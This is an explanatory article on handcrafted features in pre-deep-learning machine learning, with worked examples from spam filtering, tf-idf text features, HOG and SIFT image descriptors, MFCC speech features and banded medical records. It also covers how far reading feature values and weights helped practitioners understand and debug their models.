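# Handcrafted features in early machine learning and what they let practitioners see

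## What a handcrafted feature was

In machine learning, a feature is a measured property of an example, such as an email, a photograph or a patient's record, that a learning program receives as a number. A feature is handcrafted when a person defines it. For example, someone might decide to count how often the word "free" occurs in an email and write the code to do so. The learning program then uses examples with known answers to determine how much weight that count should have in the decision.

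This division of labour lasted roughly from the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel's checkers program scored board positions by properties he had chosen, to the early 2010s, when neural networks that find their own features took over speech and image recognition. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), reviewing the change for *Nature*, wrote that for decades a pattern-recognition system needed careful engineering and considerable knowledge of its subject before any learning could start. Most of that effort went into the feature extractor, the code that turns raw data into numbers. The end date is approximate, because many practical systems in 2015, including some in credit scoring, still ran a simple classifier on hand-engineered features. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes FICO's credit-scoring models, which used features such as a borrower's debt ratio and number of late payments.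 FICO gave interpretability as a reason for choosing that type of model.

The usual learners were too simple to work from raw data. A linear model multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. LeCun and colleagues give the example of photographs of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two Samoyeds in different poses can differ at almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may differ at very few. No weighted sum of pixels can group the two dogs together and exclude the wolf, so someone had to find measurements that depend on the kind of animal and not on its pose.

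### One email, from text to decision

Suppose this email arrives from a stranger:

> Congratulations! You have won a FREE holiday. Call now to claim your FREE prize!!!

The person who wrote the filter defined three features. The first, x₁, is the number of times "free" occurs, in capitals or not. The second, x₂, is the number of exclamation marks. The third, x₃, is 1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book and 0 otherwise. For this email the extractor returns (2, 4, 0). This list, called the feature vector, is all the learning program receives about the message, so it gets no information about a holiday, a prize or a request to call.

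The model has a weight for each feature and one constant, b, which sets the score of a message whose features are all zero. The score is

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Say that training has produced b = −3, w₁ = 1.2, w₂ = 0.5 and w₃ = −4. Then

s = −3 + (1.2 × 2) + (0.5 × 4) + (−4 × 0) = 1.4

A score can be any number, positive or negative, so the model passes it through the logistic function, which squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

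p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Here exp(−1.4) is about 0.25, so p, the model's probability that the email is spam, is about 80%. If the same text had come from a friend in the address book, the score would have been −2.6 and the probability about 7%.

The score is the log-odds of spam, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the message is spam. A probability of 0.80 means odds of about 4 to 1, and the logarithm of that is 1.4. Log-odds are useful because evidence adds up on this scale but not on the probability scale. With no features present, the example filter gives a message a 5% chance of being spam. The two occurrences of "free" add 2.4 to the score and raise the probability to 35%. The four exclamation marks add only 2.0, but they raise it from 35% to 80%. Adding the exclamation marks first would change the intermediate percentage, but the two features would still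 add 2.4 and 2.0 to the score.

The designer still has to choose a probability threshold for marking a message as spam. With a threshold of 0.5, the holiday email goes to the spam folder. But most people would rather delete some junk by hand than lose a legitimate message to a false alarm. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, therefore treated a message as junk only above 99.9%. That is a log-odds of about 6.9, so the holiday email, at 1.4, would go to the inbox. They doubted that their method gave accurate probabilities, but kept the threshold because it looked reasonable against the scores they saw. Avoiding false alarms also lets more spam through. Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues (1999), in *SPAM E-mail Database*, reported that about 7% of messages were misclassified in typical use of their data, and that allowing no false alarms let 20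 to 25% of the spam through.

### Where the weights came from

A training program learned the weight of 1.2 for "free" from a training set, a collection of emails that people had already labelled as spam or legitimate. This kind of model is called logistic regression. To train it, the program computes p for each email and compares it with the label y, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. It then adds to each weight a small step size times (y − p) times the value of the corresponding feature. It repeats this over the whole collection many times, until the errors stop shrinking.

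One step shows what training can and cannot do. Imagine that the training set contains a note from a school whose address the recipient has never saved:

> Free parking and free cake at the school fair! Games! Music! Bring the family!

The school's note also has the feature vector (2, 4, 0), so the model gives it the same 80% chance of being spam, but it isn't spam. With a step size of 0.1, the program lowers w₁ from 1.2 to 1.04, w₂ from 0.5 to 0.18, and b from −3 to −3.08. The address-book weight doesn't change because x₃ was 0. The note now scores −0.28, or 43%, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so it gets through. The holiday spam gets through too, because the two messages have the same vector and no choice of weights can separate them. Only another feature could, and a person can see this in a few seconds by comparing the two vectors.

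Practitioners test whether the weights work on new mail by using labelled examples that were kept out of training. Sahami and colleagues trained their filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that had arrived later. Besides the words in each message, they gave it about 35 handpicked phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other features, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu. Most of those 20 came from one short brainstorming meeting. The filter let through 93.4% of the legitimate test messages when it used words alone, and all of them when every feature was available. These percentages imply that the number of legitimate messages blocked fell from five out of 76 to none, so the gain is real but based on very few emails.

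Results on a test set also apply only to similar mail. These messages came from folders whose owners had already thrown away much of their legitimate mail. When the same researchers ran a filter on everything one user received in a week, it caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged three of 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was a junk message that somebody had forwarded with the remark "Check out this spam...". The other two were news stories about hype in the search-engine business. The researchers explained all three errors by reading the emails and did not report which features had raised the scores.

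### Values, weights and contributions

To understand what a linear model is doing, a person can look at the feature values for one example, the weights the model learned from all the training examples, or each feature's contribution to one decision, which is its weight times its value. People often conflate these as "seeing what the model sees", but they can lead to different conclusions.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example of a model that estimates the probability that a film review is positive. The reviewer calls the film hokey and the writing second-rate, then admits to enjoying it. The model's weights are made up for teaching.

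| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Number of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Natural logarithm of length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |
| Constant b | | | 0.1 |
| Score | | | 0.83 |

The score gives a probability of 0.70, so the model classes the review as positive. Length added more to the score than anything except the positive words, and the exclamation-mark feature added nothing, because the review has none. The review has 66 words and punctuation marks. If the same counts came from a text of 20, the score would fall to almost exactly zero, a probability of about 0.5. The classification therefore depends on the review's length, which is hard to notice from the values or the weights alone.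 The values show three positive words against two negative ones, which makes the result seem natural, and the weights make exclamation marks seem important and length minor.

Weights are hard to compare partly because features have different units. In the data that Hopkins and colleagues collected, each email is described by 57 numbers. Most are the percentage of the email's words that match a given word, and average well under 1. Another is the total number of capital letters, which averages 283 and reaches 15,841. A weight per capital letter will look tiny beside a weight per percentage point, regardless of how much each feature affects the score. The common remedy is to standardize each feature by subtracting its average from each value and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every weight refers to a typical amount of variation.

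Even after rescaling, each weight still depends on the other features in the vector. In Lipton's example of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also mark old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because people at high risk are also more likely to get the vaccine. A reader can see all the arithmetic in both versions of the model, but could still go wrong by taking the sign to mean that vaccines cause or prevent flu.

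### Features that nobody defined

Anyone can also look at the input to a neural network that receives pixels or text, and a photograph is easier to take in than a list of 57 numbers. The network differs from a model with handcrafted features in what happens between the input and the answer. It computes weighted sums of the pixels, passes each through a simple non-linear function, uses the results as inputs to another layer of weighted sums, and so on. Those intermediate results are its features, and training determines them along with the rest of the model. In image networks, as LeCun and colleagues describe them, features in the first layer typically respond to edges at particular angles and places, those in the second to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of familiar objects. Researchers had to learn this by studying trained networks, because no engineer had specified beforehand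 what any of the features should measure.

A neural network's weights are also ordinary numbers that a person can print, though a typical system of 2015 might have had hundreds of millions of them. Most of them apply to quantities that have no name. Multiplying a weight by a pixel's value also doesn't give that pixel's share in the decision, because a pixel's effect depends on the pixels around it.

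Handcrafted features were usually used with simple models, but they didn't have to be. The speech-recognition networks that broke records in 2009 took in handcrafted features, which were coefficients computed from short stretches of sound, and learned further features from them. A person could read every value such a network received and still have little idea what the network did with them.

### The claim and its parts

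People who worry about opaque models tend to think well of handcrafted features, on the grounds that practitioners could see what a model received and so catch its mistakes. This claim combines several statements, and one can be true while another is false.

- *People could read the exact values the model received.* This is true almost by definition, since the extractor's output is a list of numbers that anyone can print.
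- *The values meant something to the person reading them.* Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, observe that features are easier to interpret when they have more meaning for a particular audience, so the answer varies with the reader as well as the feature. Lipton points out that some features are so heavily engineered, or so anonymous, that their values explain nothing.
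- *People could tell how the model used the values.* For linear models this is the textbook position, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still holds that the size and sign of a weight directly indicate a feature's contribution. The film review shows why the value has to come in as well. Size matters too: Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features can be less transparent than a compact neural network.
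- *Looking at these things led people to find mistakes.* This one is about history and not about mathematics. Somebody had to look, the fault had to show in the features or the weights, and the person looking had to know enough to recognise it.

In the email data that Hopkins and colleagues used, the word "george" and the number 650 are signs of legitimate mail. Both features are easy to read, but they work because of how the data was collected. The legitimate messages came from the collectors' own work and personal email, and the data's donor was George Forman of Hewlett-Packard Labs in Palo Alto, whose telephone number began with 650. The documentation warns that anyone building a filter for general use would have to hide such clues or gather legitimate mail from a much wider range of people. Without that note, a stranger could read both features correctly and not know that they marked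 the collectors' own mail rather than legitimate mail in general.

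## How people turned text, images, sound and medical records into features

In the email example, the extractor reduced a spam message and a school's invitation to the same three numbers, so no model trained on those numbers could tell them apart. Every feature design carries this risk, because the model never receives what the extractor leaves out. Practitioners used different methods to extract features from text, images, sound and medical records, and each method left out different information.

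### Text

The standard method for text was the bag of words. The designer fixes a vocabulary, and the extractor counts how often each word in it occurs in the document. Each count is one feature. Before counting, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or other strings, and usually lowercases them and drops very common words. As IEEE's *Bag of words model* points out, a document of 300 tokens leaves more than 99% of the counts at zero if the vocabulary has 50,000 words. To read such a vector, people print only the words that occur.

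Raw counts give common words too much influence. In a collection of documents about the car industry, nearly every one contains "auto", as Stanford NLP Group's *Inverse document frequency* notes, so the word does little to distinguish one document from another. The usual correction multiplies each count by the word's inverse document frequency, or idf:

idf = log(N / df)

N is the number of documents in the collection, and df is the number that contain the word. The word's tf-idf (tf stands for term frequency) is its count multiplied by its idf. According to the Stanford NLP Group's *Tf-idf weighting*, it is highest when a word "occurs many times within a small number of documents".

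Suppose the whole collection consists of two sentences:

> The big dog bit the small dog.
>
> The vet examined the small cat.

With logarithms to base 2, a word found in only one sentence has an idf of log₂(2/1) = 1, and a word found in both has an idf of log₂(2/2) = 0.

| Word | Count, first sentence | Count, second sentence | idf | tf-idf, first | tf-idf, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
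| small | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| big | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| vet | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| examined | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"The" and "small" get zero weight because both sentences contain them. In a larger collection, "small" would get some weight. A tf-idf value therefore depends on the rest of the collection, and adding documents can change the features of an unedited sentence.

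The Stanford group also gives figures from 806,791 Reuters news articles. The words "try" and "insurance" occur almost equally often, 10,422 and 10,440 times, but "try" appears in 8,760 articles and "insurance" in only 3,997. Using base-10 logarithms, their idfs are 1.96 and 2.31. Articles that contain "insurance" use it 2.6 times on average, compared with 1.2 times for "try". Term frequency and idf therefore both give "insurance" a higher weight, which is reasonable because an article that keeps mentioning insurance is probably about it.

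Karen Spärck Jones, a British computer scientist, proposed idf in 1972 for ranking search results. It began as a rule of thumb, and Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, writes that it has been hard to beat, even with much more carefully worked-out schemes. He also explains why it makes sense to use a logarithm. The fraction df/N estimates the probability that a random document contains the word. If words occurred independently, the probability of finding two together would be the product of their separate probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums. Idf values can then be added, much like the log-odds in a spam score. Words are not independent ("free" and "prize" often appear together), and Robertson treats the assumption as a simplification. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because changing it multiplies every value by the same number.

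The bag of words loses word order. "The small dog bit the big dog" has exactly the same features as the first sentence above, although it reverses which dog bit the other. Stanford NLP Group's *Term frequency and weighting* gives the example of "Mary is quicker than John" and its reverse. Losing word order does little harm when the task is to find a document's topic, but it matters more when the task is to identify an opinion. *Thumbs up?*, a 2002 study of film reviews by Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, found that reviewers often build up expectations and then say the film fails to meet them. One review praises a film's plot, lead actors and supporting cast before concluding that it can't hold up. Most of the opinion words in that review are positive, so a program that only counts them would probably classify it as positive.

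Designers could recover part of what they had lost by adding features. Stanford NLP Group's *Features for text*, from a 2008 textbook, gives the example of "ethnic cleansing". Alone, "ethnic" might suggest an article about food or the arts, and "cleansing" one about the home, but together they suggest world news. Parts of words can help with words that never appeared in training, since an unknown word ending in "-rase" is probably an enzyme. Designers also merged features. They might replace every chemical formula with the same token, which removes thousands of rare features but loses which chemical each formula named. Where one token ended and the next began could also matter, as it did for the spam filters Paul Graham wrote in the early 2000s.

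### Images

In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published the histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, as a way to find people in photographs. A person's clothes and the lighting can change almost every pixel, but the outline of a head above shoulders changes much less. HOG therefore records how strongly brightness changes in each direction in each region of the image.

The extractor starts with differences between neighbouring pixels. If a pixel's left and right neighbours have brightness 100 and 103, and its neighbours above and below have 99 and 103, the horizontal gradient is 3 and the vertical gradient is 4. The combined gradient has a magnitude of √(3² + 4²) = 5 and an angle of arctan(4/3), about 53 degrees. Brightness changes fastest in that direction, so the edge runs at right angles to it.

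Next, the extractor divides the picture into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and makes a histogram for each cell. The histogram has nine bins, each covering 20 degrees, with centres at 10, 30, 50 degrees and so on up to 170. Every pixel adds its magnitude to the bins nearest its angle. At 53.1 degrees, the example pixel lies between the bins centred on 50 and 70, and it divides its vote of 5 according to how close it is to each:

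- the 50-degree bin gets 5 × (70 − 53.1)/20 = 4.2
- the 70-degree bin gets 5 × (53.1 − 50)/20 = 0.8

Dalal and Triggs split each edge's vote between neighbouring orientation bins, because otherwise an edge that turned from 59 to 61 degrees would move its whole vote from one bin to the next. They also split each vote between neighbouring cells, for the same reason.

The last step corrects for contrast. The extractor joins the histograms of four adjoining cells into a block of 4 × 9 = 36 numbers, then normalizes them (BINUS University, 2017). The simplest version divides each number by the square root of the sum of their squares. If stronger sunlight doubles every gradient in the block, it also doubles the divisor, so the result stays the same.

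Dalal and Triggs used windows 64 pixels wide and 128 high, which contain 8 cells across and 16 down. Blocks overlap by half, so each starts one cell further along than the last. That leaves room for 7 positions across and 15 down, and the feature vector has

7 × 15 × 36 = 3,780 numbers.

The cells have 8 × 16 × 9 = 1,152 histogram entries in total. The vector is longer because most cells belong to four blocks, and each block scales the cell's entries by a different amount.

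Much of the photograph is missing from those 3,780 numbers. Adding 50 to the brightness of every pixel changes no gradient, so overall brightness is gone. Nearly all the colour is gone too, because the extractor keeps only the gradient from the colour channel that changes most at each pixel. The bins stop at 180 degrees, so a dark coat against snow and a white coat against a dark wall produce the same directions. An edge can also move by a pixel or two inside its cell with little effect. Dalal and Triggs wanted a person detector to ignore these things, but people use some of them to recognise what they are looking at. When other researchers later turned HOG vectors back into pictures, the missing detail helped explain the detector's false alarms.

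SIFT, an earlier method by the computer scientist David Lowe, does something similar with small patches around distinctive points in an image. It rotates and scales each patch to a standard orientation and size, so that the same corner of a building gives similar numbers from nearer or further away. It then divides the patch into a 4 by 4 grid and makes a histogram of eight directions for each square, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. A photograph can yield hundreds of these patches, which later systems summarised in one long vector, such as a Fisher vector.

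The pixels in an image file have already been processed. *The Death of Feature Engineering is Greatly Exaggerated*, by Warden, describes the steps. A camera's sensor measures different colours at different points, and software fills in the gaps to make a regular grid. The software then adjusts the white balance and applies gamma correction, a curve that reserves more of the available brightness levels for dark tones, where the eye is more sensitive. Warden counts all this as feature engineering for human vision. Because of gamma correction, a gradient of 3 in a HOG calculation represents a smaller difference in light in a shadow than in a bright sky.

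### Sound

Speech recognition used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. The mel scale approximates how people hear pitch. Davis and Mermelstein (1980), in *Comparison of Parametric Representations for Monosyllabic Word Recognition in Continuously Spoken Sentences*, computed them as follows:

1. Remove frequencies above 5,000 Hz and measure the sound wave 10,000 times a second.
2. Take 256 of these measurements, which cover 25.6 milliseconds, and fade them out towards both ends. Each new stretch, or frame, begins 6.4 milliseconds after the previous one, so frames overlap.
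3. Use a Fourier transform to find how much energy the frame has at each frequency.
4. Add up the energy in 20 overlapping frequency bands, giving the most weight to the middle of each. The bands are evenly spaced up to about 1,000 Hz and get wider above that, because the ear separates low frequencies more finely than high ones.
5. Take the logarithm of each band's energy.
6. Combine the 20 logarithms into ten coefficients with a cosine transform.

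If Xₖ is the log energy in band k, the coefficient numbered i is

cᵢ = X₁ cos(0.5iπ/20) + X₂ cos(1.5iπ/20) + … + X₂₀ cos(19.5iπ/20)

Four bands are enough to show what the cosines do, with the 20 in the formula replaced by 4. Say the log energies from low to high frequency are 4, 3, 2 and 1, roughly the pattern of a vowel. For the first coefficient the four cosines are 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so

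c₁ = (4 × 0.92) + (3 × 0.38) − (2 × 0.38) − (1 × 0.92) = 3.1

A hiss like "s" has more energy at high frequencies. With the log energies reversed to 1, 2, 3 and 4, c₁ becomes −3.1. The first coefficient thus compares low frequencies with high ones. The second coefficient uses the cosines 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 and 0.71, so it compares the outer bands with the middle ones. It is zero for both of these sounds. Later coefficients measure increasingly fine patterns.

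The cosines for each coefficient add up to zero, so the coefficients don't change when all four log energies rise by the same amount. This happens if someone speaks the vowel louder and doubles the energy in every band. Loudness would appear in a coefficient numbered zero, the sum of the log energies, which Davis and Mermelstein left out. They suspected that leaving it out hurt recognition. Of eight errors they describe for one speaker, two were confusions between "bar" and "mar" and two between "pool" and "fool". They thought the rise and fall of energy over time might help with such pairs.

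The recipe also discards the relative timing of the waves within a frame, since step 3 keeps only their energy. The wide bands and the limit of ten coefficients remove much of the speaker's pitch too, because they smooth away most of the closely spaced peaks that a voice produces in the spectrum. This suits a program that has to recognise "keep" at any pitch, but it would be a poor choice for one that had to tell a question from a statement by its intonation.

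### Medical records

Medical records already contain named measurements, but practitioners still had to design features from them. A linear model, for example, can give age only one weight. If that weight is 0.03 per year, ageing from 20 to 50 adds 0.9 to the log-odds of dying, and so does ageing from 60 to 90, which is wrong for most diseases.

In a 1990s study of pneumonia patients, medical experts cut each continuous measurement into ranges that made clinical sense. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the experts split age into ten ranges, from 18–39 and 40–54 up to 84–88 and 89 or over. Each range becomes a feature that is either 1 or 0. A patient of 70 gets a 1 for 69–72 and a 0 for the other nine ranges. The model learns a separate weight for each range, so the predicted risk can stay flat through early adulthood and climb steeply in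 old age.

The bands discard every difference inside them, so the learning program receives the same value for patients aged 18 and 39 but different values for patients aged 39 and 40. The first band covers 22 years and the 73–75 band covers three, because the experts kept more detail where they expected it to matter. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that learns a curve for each measurement, and the curve for age broadly supports the experts' choice. It is flat up to 50 and rises fastest between 66 and 90. It also has small jumps at 67 and 86, which a banded model could not have shown because they fall inside the bands 64–68 and 84–88. The researchers thought the first jump might be real, perhaps because people retire at around 65, and the second might be an artefact of the model.

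They also tested how much the bands weakened predictions by training the same kind of model with the experts' ranges in place of the continuous values. Its AUC on test patients was about 0.01 lower than the 0.857 of the model with continuous values. AUC here is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so the banded model would put about one more pair in every hundred in the wrong order. This figure covers all the continuous measurements together, so the effect of the age bands alone is unknown. The loss is small, and the bands let a doctor read ten weights at a glance.

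Other information was lost before anyone trained a model. In the same records, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, because whoever prepared the data used 0 for both "not measured" and "normal". The normal range was apparently 40 to 120, since no patient has a recorded rate between those values. An athlete with a resting pulse of 45 and a feverish patient with one of 115 would both have received a 0. Caruana and colleagues noticed this only when the curve for heart rate had an odd shape.

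### How designers chose

Most designs started from knowledge of the subject. The widening frequency bands came from research on hearing, the age bands came from doctors, and HOG came from the observation that outlines vary less than pixel values. In 2008, the Stanford textbook still described feature engineering as "a human craft, rather than something done by machine learning". It added that any such technique ultimately had to be evaluated on suitable data.

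Testing mattered because plausible ideas often failed. Pang and colleagues asked two graduate students in computer science to list words that would identify positive and negative film reviews. One list had "dazzling" and "brilliant" as positive words and "terrible" and "unwatchable" as negative ones. A program that counted these words classified 58% of the reviews correctly with one student's list and 64% with the other's, where guessing would give 50%. The lists were short, and with the first student's list three quarters of the reviews ended in a tie, mostly because they contained none of the words. But the choice of words also mattered, since a third list of just 14 items, which the researchers made after looking at word counts in the reviews, reached 69%. It included "still" and the question mark, which few people would think of unprompted. Both make sense afterwards, because reviewers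 write things like "Still, though, it was worth seeing" and "What was the director thinking?" The researchers acknowledge that the 69% is somewhat inflated, because the counts included the reviews used for testing.

They then compared whole sets of features on 1,400 reviews. They divided the reviews into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. One of their learners was a support vector machine, a linear model whose training looks for the widest possible gap between the two classes. It produced these accuracies:

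| Features | Number of features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, counted | 16,165 | 72.8% |
| Single words, present or absent | 16,165 | 82.9% |
| Single words and word pairs | 32,330 | 82.7% |
| Word pairs only | 16,165 | 77.1% |
| Words tagged with their part of speech | 16,695 | 81.9% |
| Adjectives only | 2,633 | 75.1% |
| The 2,633 most frequent words | 2,633 | 81.4% |
| Words tagged with their position in the review | 22,430 | 81.6% |

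With 1,400 reviews, chance alone can move an accuracy by about a percentage point, so the table gives no reason to prefer 82.9% to 82.7%. The larger gaps are informative. Frequent words did six points better than the same number of adjectives, even though adjectives seem the obvious carriers of opinion and the students had listed almost nothing else. Recording only whether a word occurs, rather than how often, raised accuracy by ten points for this learner, although it had worsened results in earlier work on sorting documents by topic. Pang and colleagues could only guess at the reason, which may be that writers repeat the words for a topic more than the words for an opinion.

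Comparisons of features depend on separate test data. Davis and Mermelstein recorded two men reading sentences in two sessions, two months apart, and compared MFCCs with four other ways of representing the sound. When they tested on the recordings used to build the recogniser, every representation scored above 95%, with little difference between them. On the other session's recordings, the recogniser identified 96.5% of one speaker's words and 95.0% of the other's with MFCCs, compared with 83.1% and 77.5% with the weakest alternative. They also chose some settings by trial. Halving the frame length made results worse, as did starting frames 12.8 milliseconds apart instead of 6.4. The experiment covered only 52 one-syllable words, cut out of the sentences by hand, and the researchers warned that the ranking might not hold for recognisers built differently.

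### Names and recipes

Anyone can understand a feature that records whether a review contains "excellent" or whether a patient is aged between 69 and 72. Most of the 46 features in the pneumonia data, such as asthma, temperature and fluid around the lungs on an X-ray, are just as clear, at least to a doctor. A tf-idf value is a little harder to interpret. The reader knows which word it refers to, but needs the word's idf to tell whether a value of 4.6 means two uses of a fairly rare word or four uses of a more common one.

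An engineer can work out what a HOG value measures from its place in the list of 3,780. It might measure gradients near 50 degrees in one particular square of the window, relative to the squares around it. That description is exact, but nobody could tell from it whether the window contains a person. The first MFCC has a rough meaning, the balance between low and high frequencies. The seventh measures how well the spectrum matches a wave with three and a half cycles across the 20 bands, and there is no everyday word for that. SIFT's 128 numbers are similar, and a photograph has hundreds of sets of them. People knew exactly what each of these features measured, which is more than they knew about a learned feature, but they learned very little from printing the values.

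A feature with a familiar name can still mislead people who don't know how it was computed. For example, a doctor who didn't know about the zeros would have misread "heart rate" for nine patients out of ten.

Sometimes a practitioner could design a feature for people to look at. Warden was collecting examples of gestures for a "magic wand" that contained motion sensors, and could not tell from six wavy lines of acceleration and rotation whether somebody had made the right movement. So Warden wrote code to reconstruct the wand's path through the air and draw it. The drawings made bad training examples easy to spot. Giving the model the drawings instead of the sensor readings also improved its accuracy. Users could look at the drawings to see why the model had failed to recognise a gesture.

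## Reading the evidence behind one decision in a spam filter

A spam filter that works on words can list the words behind each verdict, and almost anyone can read the list. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) prints such lists for four emails, along with the formulas behind them. Paul Graham, a programmer, had first spent about six months writing rules by hand. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam proved much harder to catch, and stricter rules caused more false alarms. So he then wrote only the rule for cutting a message into tokens, and a program worked out from his own mail how much each token should count.

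### From counts to a verdict

The program started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It read each message in full, including any HTML code and the headers, which record details such as the sender, date and route. Letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs could form part of a token, and any other character ended one. The program ignored case and skipped tokens made only of digits.

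If a token occurs b times in the spam and g times in the legitimate mail, its spam probability is

p = (b/S) / (b/S + 2g/L)

where S and L are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages. The program caps b/S and 2g/L at 1 and ignores any token for which b + 2g is less than 5. Suppose a word occurs 40 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail. Then b/S is 0.01, 2g/L is 0.005, and p is 0.67.

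Without the 2, p would be 0.80. Graham doubled the counts for legitimate mail to reduce false alarms, and found by trial and error that this worked well. He also kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99, because a word that had appeared only in spam would otherwise get a probability of 1 and could decide the message's classification by itself.

When a new email arrives, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from .5. A token it has never met gets .4. It then combines the fifteen:

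P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

This is the same as adding log-odds, because P/(1 − P) equals the product of the fifteen values of p/(1 − p). Graham treated an email as spam if P was above .9, which means a sum above 2.20.

### One spam in full

Graham chose the following example because it was unusual, with strong evidence on both sides. The probabilities are his, rounded here, and the last column converts them to log-odds.

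| Token | Spam probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| madam | .99 | 4.60 |
| promotion | .99 | 4.60 |
| republic | .99 | 4.60 |
| shortest | .047 | −3.00 |
| mandatory | .047 | −3.00 |
| standardization | .073 | −2.53 |
| sorry | .082 | −2.41 |
| supported | .090 | −2.31 |
| people's | .090 | −2.31 |
| enter | .908 | 2.28 |
| quality | .892 | 2.11 |
| organization | .125 | −1.95 |
| investment | .857 | 1.79 |
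| very | .148 | −1.75 |
| valuable | .823 | 1.54 |

Before rounding, the seven tokens that suggest spam add 21.51 and the other eight subtract 19.28. The sum is 2.23, which gives Graham's figure of .9027, so the filter only just caught this email.

The list lets a person work out what would have happened without a given word. "Madam" comes from the greeting "Dear Sir or Madam", which never appeared in Graham's legitimate mail. If the sender had left out "madam", the sum would have dropped to −2.37 and the probability to .09. But the real filter would have used another token in its place. That token could have added or subtracted at most 1.54, because its probability couldn't be further from .5 than that of "valuable". The final probability would therefore have been between .02 and .30, and the spam would have reached the inbox.

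Graham called "enter" a genuine miss, but added that the method can tolerate quite a lot of misses. The word got its high probability mostly from instructions for unsubscribing, and this email used it innocently. Here the miss helped, because without "enter" the sum would have been −0.06, and even the strongest possible replacement would have raised the probability only to .82. Nobody could have learned from the verdict alone that the filter caught this spam because of a word used innocently.

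Most spam gave a less varied list. In Graham's typical example, all fifteen tokens had a probability of .99, including "$7500", "platinum", "unsecured" and "bluefoxmedia". The message contained more than fifteen such tokens, and the program used the first ones it came to. Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, noted that when many tokens tie, the order in which they happen to fall can decide the result. This matters most when a message has many tokens at both limits, .01 and .99. Tim Peters, a programmer who tested Graham's scheme while working on a filter called SpamBayes, found that such ties often caused bad errors. Peters (2003), in *spamprob combining*, described messages with up to hundreds of words at .01 and hundreds more at .99. For those messages, a reader could still see from the fifteen tokens what evidence the program had used, but not how much opposing evidence it had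 left out.

### What Graham learned from reading tokens

Some of the strongest evidence was surprising, and Graham wrote that the statistics had immediately proved cleverer than he had been. The token "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. "Per" and "FL" were also good signs. The word "describe" was evidence against spam, since it appeared in none of the 4,000 spam messages.

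Graham could usually explain a word's probability afterwards. "Republic" had a high probability because it often appeared in scam emails from Nigeria and occasionally in spam that mentioned Korea. He pointed out that dubious business offers often involve countries whose formal names include the word, so the pattern was likely to hold for other spam too.

The lists also showed why the filter failed. One spam got through because it was full of words from Graham's working life. The words "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris" (the name of a friend) all had spam probabilities of .01, and those of "graham" and "paul" were nearly as low. "Guarantee", "cgi" and "prices" were evidence of spam, but the fifteen log-odds add up to about −35.3, strongly toward non-spam.

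Graham thought this email would probably be blocked by the filter of someone who didn't specialise in programming languages or have a friend called Morris, since the top five words would then be neutral. By his own numbers, that change alone isn't enough to block it. Without those five words the sum is still −12.3, and the strongest possible replacements would raise the probability only to .62. His conclusion is still plausible, because "paul" and "graham" would mean little in a stranger's mail and many other probabilities would also differ.

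### Splitting "free" by its place

In the 2002 filter, every occurrence of "free" had a spam probability of .7602. For the 2003 version Graham kept capitals, let exclamation marks form part of a token, and marked tokens that came from the subject line, a web address, or the lines naming the sender and recipient. The single feature became many:

| Token | Where it occurs | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|
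| FREE | Subject line | .9999 |
| free!! | Body | .9999 |
| free | "To" line | .9998 |
| free | Subject line | .9782 |
| free! | Body | .9199 |
| Free | Body | .9198 |
| free | Web address | .9091 |
| FREE | Body | .8747 |
| free | "From" line | .7636 |
| free | Body | .6546 |

The old token always added 1.15 to the log-odds. The new ones add between 0.64, for an ordinary "free" in the body, and 9.21, for "FREE" in the subject line. A filter with these features now scores the school's "Free parking and free cake" differently from a spammer's "FREE holiday".

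The number of tokens the filter recognised rose from about 23,000 to 187,000. With the same mail spread over more tokens, the filter had less evidence about each and was more likely to encounter one it had no record of. When it had no exact match for a token, such as "FREE!!!" in a subject line, Graham had it look up less specific versions and use the one whose probability was furthest from .5.

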